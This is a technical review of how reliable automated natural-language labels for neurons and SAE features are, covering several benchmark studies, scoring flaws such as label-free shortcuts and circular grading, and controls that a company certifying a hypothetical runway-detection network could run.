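In 2023, Bills and colleagues published labels for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, each with a simulation score. Only about 1,700 labels, or 0.6%, scored at least 0.8. They took such a score to mean that, according to GPT-4, the label accounted for most of the text on which the neuron was most active. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, by Huang, Geiger and colleagues, tested a random sample of 300 of these labels, so its results describe high-scoring labels rather than typical ones.

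To find false positives, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each label and put them into sentences, then checked whether the neuron was active on them. To find false negatives, they searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron was active and had GPT-3.5 decide whether the text fit the label. They read the test sentences themselves, found more than 95% of them valid, and removed the rest.

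The average precision was 0.64, so a neuron was active on 64% of the test items that fit its label. The average recall was 0.50, so the labels covered only half of the text on which the neurons were active. One neuron, labelled "color-related words", was active in a sentence about a violet and pink sky but not on "magenta". It was also active in a sentence about a woman opening a bakery. The labels were much better than chance, since labels paired with random neurons predicted nothing. But the average label would fall short of the invented requirement for the landing system on both measures, since each had to be 90%.

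Among the 300 labels in the sample, a higher score did not indicate a better label. The correlation between the score and F1, which combines precision and recall, was −0.1. All the scores were between 0.8 and 1, and a strong correlation is less likely in such a narrow range. Still, a company could not have found the faithful labels by raising the pass mark.

Huang and colleagues show how a wrong label can get a perfect score. The original pipeline graded each label on ten texts, five on which the neuron was most active and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" but has the label "years 2000 and 2001". If one text in a thousand contains "2001", there is about a 0.5% chance that at least one of the five random texts contains it, so the test will almost never detect that half of the label is wrong.

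The researchers also tested whether the neurons had the effects their labels suggested. In one task, the network completes "The capital of Canada is". The researchers took neurons whose labels were about places, replaced their activations with those from a sentence about another country, and checked whether the network named that country's capital. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their labels changed the answer about as often as randomly chosen neurons. Labels about numbers did somewhat better.

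Neurons chosen because their activity closely followed the relevant words had a much larger effect. The network therefore contained neurons that mattered for these tasks, but the labels identified them poorly. Labelling single neurons may be part of the problem, because the researchers found no task in which changing one neuron changed the answer.

Vague wording made the labels harder to test. More than 30% of the published labels contained the phrase "related to". A label such as "mentions of pizza and related food items" might cover all Italian food or only the ingredients of a pizza. The tester has to choose a reading, and that choice affects the error rate.

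Later pipelines changed much of this method. They usually label SAE features, show the explainer weaker activations as well as the strongest, and often grade labels by detection or fuzzing. The figures of 0.64 and 0.50 therefore do not estimate how well current labellers work. Researchers still do not know the correct label for a feature in a trained network, so they have also tested explainers on problems with known answers.

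### Functions with known answers

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) tested whether language models could work out what each of more than 2,000 purpose-built functions did. Some functions do arithmetic or rearrange letters, and others return facts, such as the capital of a country. The functions most like features return a high value for words associated with a concept, such as road transport. An agent could run a function on any inputs it chose before describing it.

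The best agent, built on GPT-4, failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. Its success rate varied widely with the kind of function and the test:

| Kind of function | Test of the agent's answer | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric | The agent's code gives values close to the true ones | 33% |
| Letters and words | The agent's code gives exactly the right outputs | 23% |
| Letters and words | A second model uses the description to pick the true example out of three | 82% |
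| Association with a concept | Same multiple-choice test | 56% |
| Factual relations | Same multiple-choice test | 78% |

The same agent failed on 77% of the functions on letters and words when its code had to be exact, but on only 18% when a second model had to choose among three examples. The second test is easier because guessing would succeed a third of the time, and a vague description is often enough to rule out the two wrong options.

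Many failures on the concept functions came from poorly chosen inputs. Agents tended to test common words such as "apple", "dog" and "car", which reveal nothing about a function that responds to spiders or to *The New York Times*. When Schwettmann and colleagues gave the GPT-4 agent ten words to start with, two of them related to the concept, its success rate rose from 56% to 89%. A version that saw the ten words but ran no experiments also reached 89%. For factual relations, the agent did best with both examples and experiments, at 92%, compared with 74% for examples alone.

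Agents also missed exceptions. One function returns a country's capital unless the country is in Asia. An agent that tries only France, Mexico and Kenya will say it returns the capital of every country. The greenhouse problem is similar, except that an agent in FIND could have tried Japan, while an explainer given twenty fixed patches cannot add one that shows a greenhouse.

Even good evidence did not guarantee a correct description. In one run, GPT-4 measured a numeric function at every whole number from −50 to 50. The output fell from 8.05 at an input of 5 to 1.23 at an input of 7, but GPT-4 reported that it fell between −6 and 0.

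These results come from 2023 models, and the functions are tidier than features in a trained network. So FIND is better evidence about the kinds of mistakes explainers make than about how often a current labeller would make them.

### Agents that test their own hypotheses

A more recent benchmark uses newer models and real network components. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) uses 84 small transformers that earlier researchers had trained to follow known programs, so the roles of the 163 components that carry out those programs are also known. For example, one network reads a row of letters and calculates what fraction so far have been "x", using one component to detect each "x" and another to do the averaging.

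The agent receives a list of the relevant components, called a circuit, and some examples of the network's inputs and outputs. It observes one component at a time, writes a hypothesis about its role, and designs an experiment to test the hypothesis. If the experiment refutes it, the agent can try again, up to three hypotheses in all. Khan and colleagues ran the agent with four language models:

| Model | Chose the right one of five broad roles | Quality of description, 0 to 1 | Identified the network's task | Code that ran without error |
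|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

Two of the models under test, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also graded each description as wrong, partly right or right. The researchers kept the lower of the two grades, partly to limit any bias of a model towards its own work. These grades agreed well with human judges' grades on a sample of 17 components. Agents scored worse on descriptions than on choosing among five broad roles, so they could often name the right broad role and still get the details wrong.

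The models were better at forming hypotheses than at planning how to test them. On the same 17 components, the researchers rated from 0 to 2 how well each hypothesis followed from the agent's observations, and the three commercial models averaged 1.94. Their test plans scored 1.71 for GPT-5.4, 1.41 for Gemini and 1.24 for Claude. GPT-5.4 then lost much of its advantage because nearly half of its code failed to run.

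In one spam-detection network, an agent guessed that a component recognises spam by combining information from earlier words, when it actually checks each word separately. The agent planned to test its guess by replacing the component's activations at the spam words and seeing whether performance dropped. A drop would have shown that the component matters for detecting spam, but not that it combines information from earlier words.

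Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the networks to Claude Code, a general programming agent, without a prescribed procedure. It identified the networks' tasks as often as the structured agent did, about 77% of the time. But it intervened on the network in only 15 cases, and in 4 cases it inferred the answer from the examples without loading the network. A certifier who saw only the final descriptions could not tell how the agent had reached each one. An answer reached without examining the network might be correct, but it provides no evidence about what the network contains.

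The ranking of the models changed when the researchers tested them on Llama 3 8B, which was not trained to follow a known program. The researchers chose ten components that Llama uses, or seems to use, to add three numbers, and determined their roles through their own experiments. Human judges rated eight of Claude's descriptions as right and two as partly right. GPT-5.4 got six right, three partly right and one wrong. Gemini, which had written the best descriptions of the small networks, got one right, two partly right and seven wrong, often because it mistook a signal that merely accompanied the answer for a cause of it. Ten components are too few to rank the models, but the reversal suggests that an error rate measured on networks trained to follow known programs may not apply to a real one.

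### When the published answer is doubtful

For real networks, the closest thing to a known answer is often an expert's published explanation. Haklay and colleagues compared their agent's descriptions with earlier studies of six circuits of 8 to 64 attention heads. GPT-5 read each description and matched it to one of the roles in the published account. Neither the agent nor the model that wrote descriptions in one go consistently matched the experts. But some disagreements pointed to problems with the published explanations.

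An earlier study described one attention head in the language model Pythia-160M as a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends mainly to the word or part of a word just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues then checked the head on 150 texts from a general corpus, and the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them. The label may fit the sentences in the original study better. But the agent would have lost points for doubting the label on a test that treated it as correct.

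An earlier study described 40 attention heads in LLaMA-7B as "value fetchers", which are supposed to find the right object when the model reads "The apple is in box C, the cat is in box D" and has to complete "Box C contains the". Haklay and colleagues tested each of the 40 heads on 500 examples. Only 12 attended most strongly to the right object more than half the time, and one did so in 2% of cases. The label may describe what the heads do together, but it describes many of the individual heads poorly.

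A second difficulty is that a language model may have been trained on the published answers. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 about the best-known of the six circuits, it listed many of the heads and their roles without running an experiment. GPT-5, the judge, also reproduced parts of the published account from memory. During the analysis itself, Claude never mentioned that it recognised the task.

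To find out how much the models relied on memory, the researchers mixed the experimental results with shuffled ones. The accuracy of the descriptions changed little until shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, then fell sharply. This drop shows that the models used the evidence. It is less clear why accuracy held up at lower noise levels, since the models may have remembered the answer or recognised the pattern despite the noise.

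A company's own runway detector would have no published circuit for the explainer to recall, but the explainer might still guess. Claude did not recognise the task with the boxes, but from a single example sentence it proposed a mechanism broadly similar to the published one. A model whose input shows that it is labelling a runway detector could likewise propose "runway edge" because such a network would be expected to have a feature for it.

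Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no expert answer. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the network's output. Each head has one set of weights that determines where it looks (KQ) and another that determines what information it passes on (OV). The researchers exchange each set separately and calculate the distance between the heads:

distance = ½ × (√JSD from exchanging KQ + √JSD from exchanging OV)

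The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much the network's predictions change and is zero if they stay the same. Groupings are scored from −1 to 1, with higher scores when the distances between heads in the same group are smaller than their distances to other heads. Across five tasks, random groupings averaged between −0.28 and −0.18, and experts' groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21. The agent's groupings fell in between on most tasks, with averages from −0.13 to 0.07.

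The test can show that an agent has grouped unlike components together, but not that the agent's descriptions are correct. If two heads do the same job and the agent gives both the same wrong description, exchanging them won't reveal the error. Haklay and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept.

### Three reviewers and 16,384 features

Kim and colleagues come closest to testing the kind of labels an applicant might submit. Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each labeled all 16,384 features of an SAE trained on the language model Gemma 2 9B. Each label had scores for fuzzing, detection and similarity in meaning to the activating texts. Three researchers with one to three years of interpretability experience reviewed the features separately, spending about two hours each.

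Nobody can read the examples for 16,384 features in two hours, so each reviewer judged a small number and a classifier extended the verdicts to the rest. The program first showed the reviewer typical cases. Once the classifier had been trained on these, the program showed the cases the classifier was least certain about, and finally those on which two additional classifiers disagreed with it. The reviewer could also set a threshold so that the classifier decided only the clearer cases at first.

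The results fell into five categories. The first number in each cell is the total after the classifier had finished, and the number in brackets is how many features the reviewer had judged personally:

| Category | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Reviewer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained: the labels fit the examples | 8,403 (41) | 7,567 (40) | 7,319 (61) |
| Noisy activation: the examples have no common pattern | 7,123 (16) | 7,369 (20) | 7,613 (25) |
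| Missed syntax: the labels omit a surface pattern | 70 (3) | 1,187 (6) | 820 (4) |
| Missed context: the labels omit a topic or tone | 731 (2) | 243 (3) | 590 (2) |
| Incoherent splitting: two features divide one concept arbitrarily | 57 (26) | 18 (16) | 42 (14) |

In all three reviews, about half of the features were well explained and most of the rest were noisy. On this evidence, the SAE causes far more failures than the explainers do. Better instructions for the explainer would not help with a feature that has no pattern to describe.

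The smaller categories are much less certain. The first reviewer found two features with missed context, and the classifier extended that verdict to 731. For the last two decisions, whether a label fits and what went wrong if it does not, the classifier used only eleven numbers per feature, which summarised the labels' scores, the agreement among the explainers and the feature's activity. Its inputs never included a label or an example. More than 99% of the verdicts came from classifiers that used the same scores, so the similar totals are weaker evidence than three complete human reviews would be.

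Kim and colleagues measured the quality of the verdicts on the 233 features that at least one reviewer had judged. One of the researchers judged all of them again, taking more time and consulting reasons written by Claude Opus 4.8. They compared the reviewers' and the classifier's verdicts with this second judgement using macro-F1, which weights the five categories equally and equals 1 for perfect agreement. The reviewers scored between 0.60 and 0.65, and the classifier between 0.23 and 0.29. The program had selected features for review because they were difficult, so the classifier may have done better on the others. The second judgement is also one person's opinion, not a known answer.

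Each of the three reviews scored between 0.37 and 0.41 on its own when it included the classifier's verdicts, and combining them raised the score to 0.62. Most of the gain came from replacing the classifier's verdicts on one reviewer's list with another reviewer's judgement. When reviewers judged the same feature, they disagreed mainly about how strict to be, with one accepting a loose pattern that another considered noise.

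Kim and colleagues tried a rule that sorted features by their automated scores alone, and it classed 58% of the noisy features as well-explained. An applicant who discarded low-scoring labels could therefore still submit many confident descriptions of features that have no clear meaning.

In one case of incoherent splitting, a feature was active on words that begin with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state". A second feature was active only on "state". Each label fit its feature's examples, but an applicant who switched off the first feature to remove the effect of "sta" words would miss "state", one of the most common.

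### Separating bad labels from bad features

Human reviewers can read the examples to decide whether a label or its feature is at fault. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) try to make this distinction automatically in *FADE*, using four measures that each range from 0 to 1.

Clarity tests whether the label is specific enough to produce the right texts. A language model writes new texts from the label, and the program compares the feature's activation on these with its activation on random texts. If P is the share of pairs in which the new text activates the feature more strongly, then:

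clarity = |2P − 1|

A label scores 0.8 if the neuron is more active on its texts in 90% of the comparisons, and 0 if the neuron is more active on them in half. Because the score is an absolute value, a label also scores well if the neuron is reliably less active on the concept.

Responsiveness applies the same formula to existing texts, which the language model has sorted by whether they clearly express the concept. Purity uses these texts but measures whether the strongest activations occur only for the concept in the label.

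Faithfulness, as FADE defines it, concerns only what the feature causes. The program sets the feature to several different strengths while the network writes, and the language model judges how often the concept appears:

faithfulness = (highest share with the feature changed − share with it switched off) / (1 − share with it switched off)

If the concept appears in 10% of the texts with the feature switched off and in 55% at the most effective strength, the result is 0.45 / 0.9, or 0.5. If no strength makes the concept more common, the result is zero.

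The combination of measures can point to the cause of a failure. One feature activates on the expression "under someone's belt" but has the label "belt". Clarity is low because texts written from the label are about trouser belts and do not activate the feature. Responsiveness and purity are high because the existing texts that mention a belt and activate the feature mostly contain the expression. A more specific label would solve the problem. A second feature's label describes its main concept correctly, but purity is low because the feature also responds to unrelated things. In that case the cause is the feature itself, which is hard to describe.

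Puri and colleagues would accept a label for a feature that responds to several unrelated things if the label listed all of them. Paulo and colleagues told their explainer not to list several interpretations, so its label could fail under FADE because of those instructions rather than the explainer's ability.

The researchers applied the measures to random samples of 1,000 features, each from a single layer of a language model. In one set of published labels for Llama 3.1 8B, the tenth with the highest simulation scores did only slightly better than the whole sample on clarity and responsiveness, and worse on purity. Puri and colleagues also found SAE features particularly difficult to describe compared with neurons, so moving from neurons to SAEs has not by itself solved the problem Huang and colleagues found.

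FADE is less independent of the pipeline than human review, because a language model writes and sorts the test texts. In most experiments that model was GPT-4o mini, whose judgements Puri and colleagues compared with those of the larger GPT-4o. The two agreed on 93% of the texts in which GPT-4o found no trace of the concept, 79% of those that clearly expressed it, and only 45% of those that partly did. FADE leaves out texts rated as partial matches. This removes the least reliable judgements, but also the borderline cases where a vague label is most likely to be wrong.

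### Why there is no single error rate

The studies count different things, so their results cannot be averaged into a single error rate for automated labels. Even within the one set of features in the reviews by Kim and colleagues, the share with wrong labels is between 5% and 9% if only a pattern that the explainers missed counts as an error, but between 49% and 55% if every feature without a well-fitting label counts.

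The higher figure is more relevant for an applicant who claims to know what a network has learned, because a confident label on a noisy feature misleads a certifier even if a better explainer could not have improved it. The lower figure would become relevant if the labeller could detect noisy features and output "no label", as the invented requirements for the landing system specify.

The error rate also depends on which features are tested. Huang and colleagues tested only labels scoring in the top 0.6%, so their results are weak evidence about the other 99.4%. An applicant's safety argument would probably use the features that most influence the output, but none of these studies measured whether such features are easier or harder to label than others.

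The same label for the same feature can score differently on different corpora. Suppose feature 2,117 is active on every patch with threshold stripes and every patch with greenhouse roofs, but its label mentions only the stripes. In a set of images with 99 striped patches for each greenhouse patch, the label covers 99% of the feature's activity and meets a 90% requirement. In images of an airport surrounded by greenhouses, the two kinds of patch might be equally common, and the label would cover only half of the activity.

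Error rates also depend on the explainer, and an explainer's ranking may change from one test to the next, as Gemini's did between the small networks and Llama 3 8B. None of these error rates comes from an image network, so a company with a runway detector would need to measure its own, using images from the places where the aircraft will fly and a definition of "wrong" fixed beforehand.

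## Whether automated scores measure the explanation

Automated scoring is much cheaper than having engineers check labels, so a qualification case would probably rely on it. The applicant would then have to show that a high score indicates a good label, but a score can be high for reasons unrelated to the label.

### A rule that ignores the label

Neuronpedia stores the results of fuzzing runs, in which a scorer judges marked tokens. Chen examined 1,001 of these runs, for 500 randomly chosen SAE features of the language model GPT-2 small. A run typically has 20 texts in which the feature is active and 5 in which it is not. Nearly all the texts are 17 tokens long.

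Chen compared the stored scorers with two simple rules that use neither the label nor the words of the text. The centre rule outputs yes if the ninth (middle) token is marked. The count rule outputs yes if the number of marks differs from the number in inactive texts.

| Method | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Centre rule | 0.979 |
| Count rule | 0.969 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (500 runs) | 0.864 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (500 runs) | 0.812 |
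| All stored scorers | 0.838 |

The centre rule works because of how the pipeline builds the texts:

1. The pipeline finds the token on which the feature is most active and cuts the text around it. In 91.3% of the active texts, this token ends up in ninth place.
2. It marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the strongest one. The ninth token is therefore nearly always among them.
3. An inactive text has no activations to guide the marks, so the pipeline chooses positions at random. But it resets the random number generator to the same seed each time, so the marks land on the same positions in every inactive text of a run, and these almost never include the ninth.
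4. A mark on the ninth token therefore almost always means that the feature is active.

The count rule relies on a different mismatch. The pipeline gives each inactive text as many marks as the active texts have active tokens on average, rounded up. But it doesn't mark tokens below the 30% level in the active texts, so inactive texts average 3.6 marks and active texts 1.9.

Neuronpedia did not store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the pipeline's current code and had to infer which version had produced the runs. A wrong guess about the seed would change where the marks fall in inactive texts. If those positions were completely random, the centre rule would score 0.880 and beat the stored scorers in only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which could easily happen by chance. The count rule does not depend on the positions, so its score of 0.969 is more reliable.

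Removing one clue can leave another. Newer Neuronpedia runs for the language model Gemma 2 2B use 127-token texts in which the strongest token can be anywhere. The centre rule scores only 0.552 on these texts. The count rule still scores 0.981, compared with 0.794 for the stored scorers, although this result rests on 27 runs for 12 features. EleutherAI's current software no longer centres the texts by default, but it always marks one particular position in the inactive ones, and a rule that checks this position scores 0.978.

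### The most that marks alone can reveal

Chen also gives an upper limit on the balanced accuracy (BA) of any rule that uses only the marks:

BA ≤ ½(1 + TV)

TV is the total variation distance, which measures how differently the marks are distributed in active and inactive texts. If P₊(s) is the share of active texts with mark pattern s and P₋(s) is the share of inactive texts with it, then:

TV = ½ Σ |P₊(s) − P₋(s)|

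The same formula works if s is simply the number of marks, as in this invented example:

| Marks in the text | Share of active texts | Share of inactive texts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 30% | 0% | 0.3 |
| 4 | 20% | 100% | 0.8 |

The differences add up to 1.6, so TV is 0.8 and no rule based on the count can score above 0.9. The rule "yes, unless there are four marks" reaches this limit, because it accepts 80% of the active texts and rejects all the inactive ones.

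If active and inactive texts had the same distribution of marks, TV would be zero and every such rule would score 0.5, no better than guessing. A pipeline could make the distributions match by giving each inactive text the marks from a randomly chosen active text for the same feature. Chen derived this fix but did not build or test it.

The limit also applies to other clues in a test's design, such as the order of the items or a patch's position in an image. In the landing system's cropped images, runway edges may often fall in the same part of the frame. A rule based only on position could then predict much of a runway-edge atom's activity.

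### Whether the scorers used the clue

The rules show that a scorer could get a high score without the label, but not that the stored scorers did so. A scorer that always followed the ninth token would have scored about 0.98, compared with the actual average of 0.838.

For the first 50 features, Chen looked at the cases where the centre clue and the right answer disagree, only 16 for each of three scorers. Each scorer accepted 9 or 10 of the 11 active texts with no mark in the centre and rejected all 5 inactive texts that had one. These few cases give no sign that the scorers relied on the centre clue.

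The number of marks may have influenced the scorers, since they tended to be more accurate on features for which the count rule was also more accurate. But features that respond sharply to one word may be easier for both, so the question remains open.

### A repaired test on natural text

Chen built a new simulation test to remove the position clue. In simulation, the scorer predicts how active the feature is on every token. For each of 49 features, the test normally uses ten 64-token passages of web text. Five contain a token that activates the feature, placed at a random position, and the other five are random passages. The main scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answer options instead of writing text.

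Jev's predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the true activations when it was given the real labels, and 0.013 when it was given shuffled labels, which belonged to other features. The real label did better than the shuffled one for 46 of the 49 features. A rule that predicted activity at the same position for every feature scored at most 0.015. Jev was therefore using the labels, and the labels carried information about the features. The 0.331 is a correlation, so it can't be compared with the centre rule's balanced accuracy of 0.979.

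Part of a simulation score can come from recognising which passages are active, without knowing which tokens matter. Chen measured this part separately and found that about 0.285 of Jev's 0.331 came instead from predictions within passages. On OpenAI's older benchmark for neurons, recognising active passages can account for a large part of the score. The benchmark's files list each neuron's five most active texts first, and a rule that predicted activity throughout those five scored 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4. GPT-4 was not given the order of the texts, so it could not have used it.

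The result for Jev depends on one company's product, whose design and training data are not public. Chen also tried Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, which scored 0.194 with real labels and 0.019 with shuffled ones. However, it beat a stricter position rule for only 25 of the 49 features. That rule is an unusually hard baseline because it used the true activations to choose the best position for each feature.

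Jev's average score on the same 49 features was 0.478 with the stored texts, and 44 of the features scored lower on natural text. The stored texts are also shorter, so the clue may explain only part of the drop. The features ranked similarly on both kinds of text (rank correlation 0.732), and a test that Chen had specified in advance did not show that the clue changes the ranking. That test could miss a moderate effect, because on artificial rankings that mixed the clue with natural-text scores, it detected the clue only once the clue's weight reached about 60%.

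The clue may therefore be less of a problem for a company that uses scores only to rank its labels than for one with a fixed pass mark. With a pass mark of 0.4, Jev's average score would pass on the stored texts and fail on natural text.

### Measures that overlook broad labels

The scoring formula can also fail to penalize a bad label. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) proposes two checks that start from a label known to fit a unit of the network. The Missing Labels Test randomly removes half of the items from those counted as fitting the label, as if the label were too narrow. The Extra Labels Test adds items at random until twice as many count as fitting, as if the label were too broad. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases.

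Of 18 measures tried on vision and language models, and on simulated units that matched a concept perfectly, only five passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union, and the area under the precision-recall curve. To pass, a measure's score had to drop noticeably for more than 90% of units in every test.

Balanced accuracy failed the Extra Labels Test because it barely drops when the label for a rarely active feature is too broad. Suppose a feature is active on 10 of 10,000 patches, and its label fits those 10 and 10 others. The label correctly excludes 9,980 of the 9,990 inactive patches, so its balanced accuracy is 0.9995. Its F1 is only 0.67, because the feature is active on just half of the patches the label fits. A label that fit only the 10 active patches would score 1 on both metrics.

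AUC, another common measure for detection and fuzzing, failed the same test. Correlation passed on a random sample but failed when half of the test items were those that activated the unit most. OpenAI's original simulation scores were computed on a similar mixture. Oikarinen and colleagues think this explains why Huang and colleagues found that GPT-2 labels with very high scores were often poor.

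An applicant could avoid this problem by using F1 on a random sample of patches, but the sample would have to be large. In the landing system's test set, the average atom is active on at most about 1.6% of patches, so 1,000 random patches would include at most about 16 active ones. Oikarinen and colleagues treat their checks as a minimum. Even a measure that passes them depends on someone correctly judging which patches fit the label.

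### Good scores from untrained networks

A label can be faithful without describing anything the network learned in training. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. They then labelled 100 features from each SAE and graded the labels by fuzzing.

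In many settings, labels for the random networks scored about as well as labels for the trained ones. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that replaced the input for each token with fresh noise, so that the network received a different input each time the same word appeared.

A random network still produces similar activations each time the same word appears. An SAE can therefore find an easily labeled feature that is active only on "trainers" or "small". Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across tokens. In random networks, features tended to concentrate on one or a few tokens at every layer. Features in the later layers of trained networks covered more varied tokens, but the average score did not reflect this difference.

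The trained and random networks were easier to tell apart when the models were smaller. Heap and colleagues also mention an earlier study in which scores clearly separated trained and random one-layer models. They do not claim that SAEs find nothing learned in trained networks.

Some of the overlap might also come from the measure used, AUC. One feature in a random network had a label about people or things with authority. Its three strongest examples all contained "Stark", in "Starkville", "Tony Stark" and the company name "Stark Raving Solutions". A measure that penalised broad labels might have given that label a low score.

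### Scores that change with the draw

A feature's score can depend on which examples the pipeline chooses, even on the same network. Van der Ben and colleagues measured this by changing one part of the pipeline at a time. They used two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, with about 250 features per experiment. To test the effect of the choice of examples, they randomly picked ten of the 100 texts on which a feature was most active, wrote a new label and scored it, and did this five times.

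They report the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

An ICC near 1 means that each feature keeps its own score when the pipeline changes, and they treat values below 0.5 as poor. The first number in each cell is for Pythia and the second for Apertus:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
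|---|---|---|---|
| Draw of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

When a model reworded a label without changing its meaning, the simulation and detection scores hardly changed, but the fuzzing scores did change. A fuzzing score may therefore depend partly on how the label is worded.

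The choice of examples matters most for an applicant who plans to keep only the best labels. For simulation and detection, the ten highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as expected by chance, which is 0.4 features on average for two random sets of ten from 250. An applicant who kept the top ten from a single draw would be choosing largely by luck, and could not detect this from the average scores, which stayed fairly steady across draws.

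If all the features are about equally easy to label, there is little variance between them, and the ICC will be low even when each score moves only slightly. A low ICC can also reflect a real difference between corpora, because a feature may behave differently in computer code and in encyclopedia articles. The study used only one scorer and one layer of each model, and it tested whether scores are consistent, not whether they are right.

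Van der Ben and colleagues suggest repeating the evaluation with several random draws before interpreting the scores. They ask for an ICC of at least 0.5 and for the top features to overlap at least twice as much as expected by chance.

### Three controls for a landing system

No aviation standard specifies when an automated score counts as evidence, but these studies suggest three controls an applicant could run before submitting one.

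A label-free baseline shows how much of the score can be achieved without the label. For the landing system, the company could write rules that use only a patch's position, the order of the items or the number of marks, and test them on the same items the scorer sees. It should choose the rules in advance and require the scorer to beat the best of them.

It should also include a model that sees the patches but not the labels. Chen trained a small scorer on Neuronpedia's texts, and it scored 0.526 on new features. The same model trained without labels scored 0.438, which is 83% as high. A company that reported only the 0.526 would credit the labels with a result that the text alone could mostly produce.

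The shuffled-label control gives each atom another atom's label and repeats the scoring. If the score hardly changes, it is not evidence for the label. Two other open models failed this control when Chen tested them on OpenAI's neurons. Their correlations for the real labels were 0.012 and 0.000, not clearly better than for shuffled labels.

Shuffling needs care in a runway detector, where many labels may be similar. If 200 of the 512 labels are "runway edge", an atom with that label has about a 39% chance of receiving the same label again. The company should therefore swap labels that differ in meaning. It could separately swap labels such as "left runway edge" and "right runway edge" to test whether the scorer can detect the finer distinction.

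For the random-network control, the company would give a copy of its detector random weights, find new atoms in it, and label and score those too. Even an untrained image network passes on some information about colour and brightness, so it might well have an atom for blue sky. If labels from the random copy score as well as those from the real detector, the scores cannot support a claim about what the network learned in training, even if every label is faithful.

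A copy of the detector saved after general pretraining but before runway training would be a useful second comparison, because it might already contain an atom for straight white lines.

The company should apply the first two controls to each label in its safety argument, since a good average can hide individual failures. In Chen's test on natural text, the real label did not score higher than the shuffled one for 3 of the 49 features. The random-network control can only compare whole sets, because the atoms in the two networks do not correspond to each other.

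A wrong label can still pass all three controls. None of them would reveal the greenhouse problem if the test images contained no greenhouses.

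## How explanations become circular

The three controls show whether a scorer uses the label, but not whether it makes the same mistakes as the explainer. Suppose an atom in the landing system is active on the edges of both runways and straight country roads, which can look alike from the air. The explainer mistakes the roads for runways and labels the atom "runway edge". If the scorer makes the same mistake, it predicts that the atom will be active on the road patches too. Its predictions then match the recorded activations, and the wrong label gets a high score.

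A check becomes circular when the label and its grade depend on the same source, so that one error can affect both. This can happen when the same model writes and grades the label, or when one model writes it and another trained on similar data grades it.

### How many wrong labels pass

The damage depends on how often labels are wrong and how often the scorer fails to notice:

share of labels that are wrong and pass = P(wrong) × P(missed | wrong)

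Suppose 10% of labels are wrong and the scorer misses 20% of those. Then 2% of all labels are wrong but pass. If shared errors raise the miss rate to 60%, this share rises to 6%. In a dictionary of 16,384 features, the number of undetected wrong labels rises from about 330 to about 980.

The company could easily mistake this change for an improvement in the labels. If the scorer accepts every correct label, the overall pass rate rises from 92% in the first case to 96% in the second because the scorer misses more errors.

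More scorers help only if they miss different labels. Suppose each scorer still misses 20% of the wrong labels, but 15% of the wrong labels fool every scorer. The table gives the share of all labels that are wrong and pass every scorer:

| Number of scorers | Errors independent | 15% of wrong labels fool every scorer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 1.53% |
| 3 | 0.08% | 1.50% |

If the scorers' errors are independent, each new scorer cuts the total to a fifth of its previous value, but the shared blind spot keeps the total at or above 1.5% however many scorers the company adds.

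To measure the miss rate, the company needs labels it knows are wrong. Shuffled labels are easy to produce but usually wrong in obvious ways, so a scorer might reject nearly all of them and still accept "runway edge" for an atom that also responds to roads. The company would have to collect the explainer's own mistakes instead. If 10% of labels are wrong, engineers who check 300 would find about 30 wrong ones. If the scorer had accepted 18 of those 30, the estimated miss rate would be 60%, with a 95% interval from about 41% to 77%.

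### Programs that fail together

Software engineers faced the same question in the 1980s with N-version programming. Several teams each write a program from the same specification, the versions run together, and the system uses the majority's answer. The expected gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently.

Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs that decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests before it ran on a million random cases.

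The programs were very reliable, and 23 of them gave the right answer in more than 99.9% of cases. If they had failed independently, two or more would have been expected to fail together in about 126 cases, based on their individual failure rates, but this happened in 1,255. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

The students had not copied from each other, and the shared faults that Knight and Leveson first identified all involved programs from both universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give the wrong answer in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Perhaps some parts of a problem are harder than others and lead different people to the same mistake.

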